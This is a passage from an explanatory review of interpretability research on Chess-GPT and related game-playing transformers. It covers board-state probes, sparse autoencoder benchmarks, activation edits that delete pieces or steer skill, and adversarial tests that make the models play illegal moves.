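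The same study checked whether Othello-GPT stores a second copy of the board. After layer 5, linear probes classified 99.4% of squares correctly. When Singh and colleagues removed the directions these probes used and trained new probes on the remaining activations, the new probes were 33% accurate, no better than chance. Any other record of the board at that layer must therefore be in a form that linear probes cannot read.

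Chess-GPT may work similarly, but the evidence from Othello doesn't establish this. Chess pieces move around, and a bishop or rook can cross the whole board, while Othello discs stay put. Another possibility is that the activations hold a compressed list of moves from which a probe happens to recover the board. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on Lichess games and found that its residual stream was path-independent, meaning that it represented a position the same way whichever moves led there. This suggests that the activations represent the position itself, at least in their model.

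### Testing sparse autoencoders on known features

A linear probe can find only what a researcher has labelled, but sparse autoencoders can be used to look for features without labels. They rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. In ordinary language models, it is hard to check whether they have found the right features, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) realised in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that board games provide such a list. For chess, the list has 64 × 12 = 768 entries, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "white knight on f3".

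They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game, on activations from layer 6 of the 8-layer Chess-GPT and of Othello-GPT, with dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 vectors. They scored them in two ways. Coverage takes the single feature that best detects each entry on the list and averages their F1 scores. Board reconstruction selects features that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a piece, combines them to rebuild positions from new games, and scores the result with F1. The best results were:

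| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, randomised model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the chessboard without labels, but rarely with one clean feature for each piece on each square. Some features detected broader situations, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The reconstruction score was 0.85 for trained models and 0.01 for randomised ones, a much wider gap than in square accuracy, because the score gives no credit for empty squares.

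Larger dictionaries scored better on coverage and reconstruction, which rely on the known features, although standard tests of how well an autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour had rated the two sizes equal. The list of known features contains only properties that the researchers thought of, so the scores don't count any real feature that an autoencoder finds outside it. Linear probes also outperformed autoencoders in the work of Davis and colleagues, who used both to edit their model's internal board and succeeded 88% of the time with probes and 41% with autoencoders.

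## Editing the board and the skill level, and testing whether the model uses them

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board position, but not that the model uses it to choose moves. A probe detects correlations, so it may pick up information that is only a by-product of another computation and that later layers don't use. Researchers working on Othello-GPT had tested whether the model used the board position by changing the activations and checking whether the predicted moves changed to match. Karvonen ran the same kind of test on Chess-GPT, for both the board position and the players' skill.

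### Deleting a piece from the internal board

The edit adds a multiple of one vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

x' = x + αp

Here x is the list of 512 activations leaving a layer, p is the probe's list of weights for one piece on one square, rescaled to length 1, and α sets the size and direction of the edit. A negative α removes the piece. The probe computes its score with the same weights, so the subtraction is bound to lower the score for that piece, but it may not change the model's moves.

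Deleting a piece at random would be a poor test, because the model probably had no plan to move it and most of its moves would stay legal. Karvonen therefore deleted the piece that the model was about to move. In his example this is a white pawn on c2:

1. Give the model the game record and take its most probable move, here the pawn from c2 to c3.
2. Remove the pawn from a copy of the real board.
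3. Subtract the "my pawn" vector of the c2 probe from the residual stream, leaving the game record unchanged.
4. Sample five moves according to the model's probabilities, and count how many are legal on the board without the pawn.

He repeated this in 5,000 positions:

| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
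| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, most moves are illegal on the altered board because the model outputs moves for the missing piece. The edit cut the larger model's share of illegal moves from 59.5% to 8%.

The edited larger model's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% of them were possible only with the piece gone. One example is moving a queen from d3 to c2 after the pawn on c2 is removed. Merely steering the model away from the pawn would not explain why it started using the pawn's square.

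### Side effects, scale and choice of layer

The edit is crude. After Karvonen deleted the c2 pawn, the probes no longer detected it, but they also detected the other white pawns less clearly. The 8% of moves that were still illegal may come from this damage or from errors in the model's internal board, and Karvonen could not tell which.

If the edit is too small, the model still tries to move the deleted piece, and if it is too large, the model writes random characters. When Karvonen searched for a suitable size separately in each position, the model made legal moves about 98% of the time. This is an upper bound, since the search allows many attempts per position. Calculating the size needed to bring the probe's score down to −10 did 1 to 2% worse than using a single size for all positions. More elaborate methods, including the step-by-step alteration that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT,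 did no better than plain subtraction.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured this sensitivity in a similar 12-layer chess model. With a well-chosen edit size, the model put 92% of its probability on legal moves for the altered board, but only a narrow range of sizes worked, and that range changed during the game. The centre of the range, relative to the size of the activations, was about 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x) at move x, which is 0.56 at the first move and close to 0.3 from the fifth. They suggest that activations carry finer detail later in a game, which a large edit can overwrite.

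Karvonen got his best results by editing several layers at once, but a single layer of the smaller model worked almost as well if it was the right one:

| Layer edited | Legal on the altered board | Percentage points above or below the unedited model (41.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
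| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Edits at the first two layers do harm, and an edit at layer 8 does almost nothing.

### Comparing the edit with other vectors

Any large enough disturbance might stop a model from playing its top move, so Davis and colleagues also edited their 12-layer model with random vectors of the same length as the probe vectors. The random vectors left the top move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe vectors. Over nearly 500,000 edits, the model gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41.0% without an edit. The 41% "success rate" they found for sparse autoencoder edits is therefore practically the same as making no edit.

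They also edited several squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, their model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then moved Black's pawns in the activations to match the position after 1.e4 e5, where White's e-pawn has no legal move. After this edit, the model gave 76% to moving the d-pawn.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows that a random vector is a fairly easy control to beat. It studied absolute pins, where a piece cannot move because moving would expose its own king, in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without searching ahead. A linear probe detected pins well, and changing the activations along the pin direction altered the model's evaluation of positions. But changing them along a placebo direction, which represented the broader fact that a king and an enemy long-range piece stand on the same line, had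 a larger effect, even though this direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. The model's recommended move rarely changed in either case.

The last problem affects Karvonen's board edit less because he counted the moves themselves. A placebo would still make the test stricter. For example, subtracting the vector for a different piece on c2, or for a pawn on another square, would show how much of the effect depends on deleting the right piece.

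### The skill vector

To change how well the model plays, Karvonen averaged its activations between turns 25 and 35 in 2,000 games by high-rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players. The skill vector is the difference:

skill vector = average in high-rated games − average in low-rated games

Adding the skill vector should push the model towards strong play, and subtracting it towards weak play. Karvonen added it to a constant term in the chosen layers, so it acted on every character of the game record without extra computation. It worked throughout the game, although he derived it from the middle of games. He kept the edits small enough that more than 98% of moves stayed legal.

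Each model then played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 in each condition. Half the conditions used the normal starting position and half used random boards, which begin after 20 randomly chosen legal moves:

| Model and board | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
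| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large drops in the last column are weak evidence that the vector represents skill, because many kinds of damage make a model play worse while leaving its moves legal. Gains are harder to produce by accident. On standard boards they were small, equivalent to about 23 Elo points for the larger model and 36 for the smaller. Karvonen attributes this to the models already imitating players stronger than themselves, since the training games average 1690 Elo. The players' and the models' ratings are on different scales, so this comparison is rough.

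On random boards, the vector of averaged activations doubled the smaller model's win rate and multiplied the larger model's by 2.6. A vector taken from the skill probe's weights gave win rates of 42.2% for the larger model and 24.7% for the smaller, which was slightly worse than averaged activations for the larger model and clearly worse for the smaller. Karvonen's paper reports that averaged activations did better in every skill test, but its figures show an exception on standard boards, where the probe's vector lowered the win rates further than averaged activations did, to 7.9% and 3.8%.

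### Why random openings hurt the model

The fall from 69.6% to 16.7% could mean that the larger model has learned only the patterns of normal games. Carlini's puzzle tests of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct left a similar question open.

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen proposes that the model is imitating weak players. Twenty random moves look like bad play, and bad players usually keep playing badly, so weak moves are a good prediction. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This result alone is modest support, because the probe had only two possible outputs and was trained on ordinary human games. The recovery with the skill vector is stronger evidence, because it shows that the model could play better from the same positions.

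Another possibility, raised by a reader in the forum discussion, is that random moves push any game towards an even result, whoever is playing. Chess-GPT's lower score would then be weak evidence about the model. To test this, Karvonen also ran his two Stockfish matches, level 2 against level 0 and level 15 against level 9, from random positions. Level 2 scored 81.2% after 20 random moves, the same as from the normal starting position, and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 did better after random moves than without them. The stronger side always played White, which may have helped it. In any case, a pull towards an even result could not have lowered Chess-GPT's score below 50%, and it fell to 16.7%.

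The imitation explanation accounts for only part of the loss. The larger model lost 52.9 percentage points on random boards, and the vector restored half of that, 26.5 points. It restored 46% of the smaller model's loss. Karvonen left open whether the rest arose because the models really cannot handle unfamiliar positions or because they have skill that a better edit could bring out.

Research on another chess model makes the second possibility more plausible. Maia-2 predicts human moves from the board position and the players' ratings, so it receives the skill level directly. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low rating settings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating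 setting, so the model still represented the threats it failed to answer.

They then retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the retraining used only activations from the highest rating setting, so the improvement did not depend on training the layer on activations from low rating settings. Without retraining, amplifying features linked to the relevant concept produced the best move 42.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% for random features.

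Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could solve at high ratings, and the concepts they studied describe the current board rather than long plans. Maia-2 also receives the board directly, while Chess-GPT must infer it from the moves. The study shows that a network can keep its chess knowledge while imitating a weak player, but it doesn't show how much knowledge Chess-GPT keeps after a random opening.

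### Opponents that look for illegal replies

All of Karvonen's tests measure averages, and a model can make legal moves 99.8% of the time while having faults that ordinary games seldom expose. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) searches for such faults. It defines a model as sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample disproves soundness.

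They trained 24 new models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, rather than testing Chess-GPT itself. The models read each move as a starting square and a landing square. The six datasets included the Lichess and Stockfish games that Karvonen had released, a smaller set of high-quality games, and three sets of random games. They used four training methods on each dataset. One was ordinary next-token prediction, and another taught the model to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. The other two were these same methods with a board probe trained alongside the model.

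In each test game the model played Black and always chose its most probable move. White played only legal moves, chosen by one of five rules. The strongest rule looked for the move after which the model would give the highest probability to some illegal reply. A game counted as a failure if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. For the model trained on Lichess games by ordinary next-token prediction, the failure rates over 1,000 openings were:

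| White's rule for choosing a move | Opening from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an illegal reply most likely | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Choose at random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Play the move the model ranks highest | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Play the move the model ranks lowest | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
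| Maximise the board probe's error | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

On ordinary test games, 99.85% of this model's moves were legal. None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one kind of opponent succeeded in nearly every game. Another 24 models with the LLaMA architecture gave the same result. More training data helped, but many models became unreliable after 150 moves (counting both sides), the length of the longest games they had seen in training.

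Some failures occur because the model ends a game too early, not because it makes an illegal move. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly by resignation or agreement, so a model trained on them learns to end games that could legally continue. These early endings account for 21.2 of the 28.7 percentage points in the third row's first column. Across the whole study, however, illegal moves caused most of the failures. Many were attempts to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check. The model can make such a mistake because it tracks the board incorrectly, has learned a rule poorly, or both.

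Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good games appear sound because they put most of their probability on a few sensible moves, which keeps play close to the games they were trained on. Random openings remove this protection, and the models fail more often as the openings get longer.

They also questioned whether the board read by probes influences the model's moves. Opponents designed to make the probe misread the board succeeded, but they provoked few illegal moves. The illegal moves they did provoke from the Lichess model were legal on the probe's board in only 19.3% of cases, so the probe usually reflected the position more accurately than the model's move did. Training a probe alongside the model made the probe almost perfectly accurate but hardly improved soundness. Finally, they calculated which small change to the activations would most improve the move prediction and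 which would most improve the probe's reading. The two directions were almost perpendicular in all 24 models.

### Which layers use the board

This result and Karvonen's board edits seem to conflict, but both can hold because the experiments looked at different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. Only a weighted sum comes between that layer and the prediction, and a weighted sum of the pieces' positions isn't enough to work out which moves are legal. A model that uses its board must therefore do so earlier, and the board a probe finds in the last layer may be left over from that use. Karvonen's single-layer edits fit this explanation. They worked best at layer 5 of 8, and at the last layer the result was 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without an edit.

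Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in a January 2026 preprint. Their probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8 of 12, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. They explain that early edits fail because the network has not yet encoded the information, and late edits fail because the network has already used that information.

Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black, while Karvonen used "mine" and "yours". This difference probably matters less, because Davis and colleagues made successful edits using white and black labels in a model with the same number of layers and the same move notation.

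This reconciliation is an inference from experiments on different models. Editing the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models would test it directly. The reconciliation doesn't contradict their main result, since a model can use an internal board and still make illegal moves when that board, or what the model has learned of the rules, is faulty.

Their random-opening results also bear on Karvonen's imitation explanation. The training records contain no illegal moves, even by weak players, so a model that perfectly imitated a beginner would still play legally. Imitation alone does not explain why illegal moves become more common after random openings, and a less accurate internal board or poorly learned rules probably contribute. This too is an inference, and it does not show how much of Chess-GPT's unrecovered win rate has the same cause. Counting its illegal moves on random boards,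 with and without the skill vector, would help separate the effects of imitation from those of board or rule errors.
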